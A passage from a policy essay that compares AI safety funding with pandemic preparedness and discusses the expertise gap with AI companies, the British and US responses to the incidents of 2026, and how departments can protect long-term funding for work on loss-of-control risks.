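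AI companies also hold most of the expertise on AI. In infectious disease, governments and universities employ many of the leading experts, so a health ministry can usually find someone who knows as much as a vaccine maker. IFP describes a large gap between what AI companies know about their models and what officials know. Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it. IFP also expects that the centre would have to pay senior researchers more than the normal civil-service maximum of about $195,000. A government that cuts its mask budget can buy masks again later, at a price, but one that loses a testing team to the companies may not be able to rebuild it in time.

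The public pays much more attention to AI than it did to pandemics in 2019, largely because of the year's incidents. On the day Burnham announced the committee, he told MPs that it should mark "the start of a new conversation about AI" (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). AISI had just warned him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). People use AI every day, so they are unlikely to forget about it as they forgot about pandemics.

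### Where neglect is likely to recur

Attention has had very different effects in Britain and the United States. Britain responded to the incidents of 2026 much as governments responded to COVID-19, with new money and a new committee. The United States had the same warnings and most of the leading developers, yet its testing centre appears to have lost funding, without an initial surge of support before the neglect.

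Governments will probably keep paying for protection against AI-assisted cyber attacks, because attacks happen often and every department can see the damage. Work on preventing loss of control of AI is much more likely to lose its funding. Its successes would be invisible, most of the benefits would go to other countries, and AI companies hold the evidence that it is needed. After only a few years without an incident, a finance ministry could move the money to something with visible results.

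A department can make this harder by asking for several years' funding at once and by naming the official who is accountable if the work stops. It should also show the Treasury what the programme would be worth if ministers cancelled it after three years. If it would be worth very little, the department should redesign the programme to deliver more of the benefit early, or secure the later funding before the programme starts.
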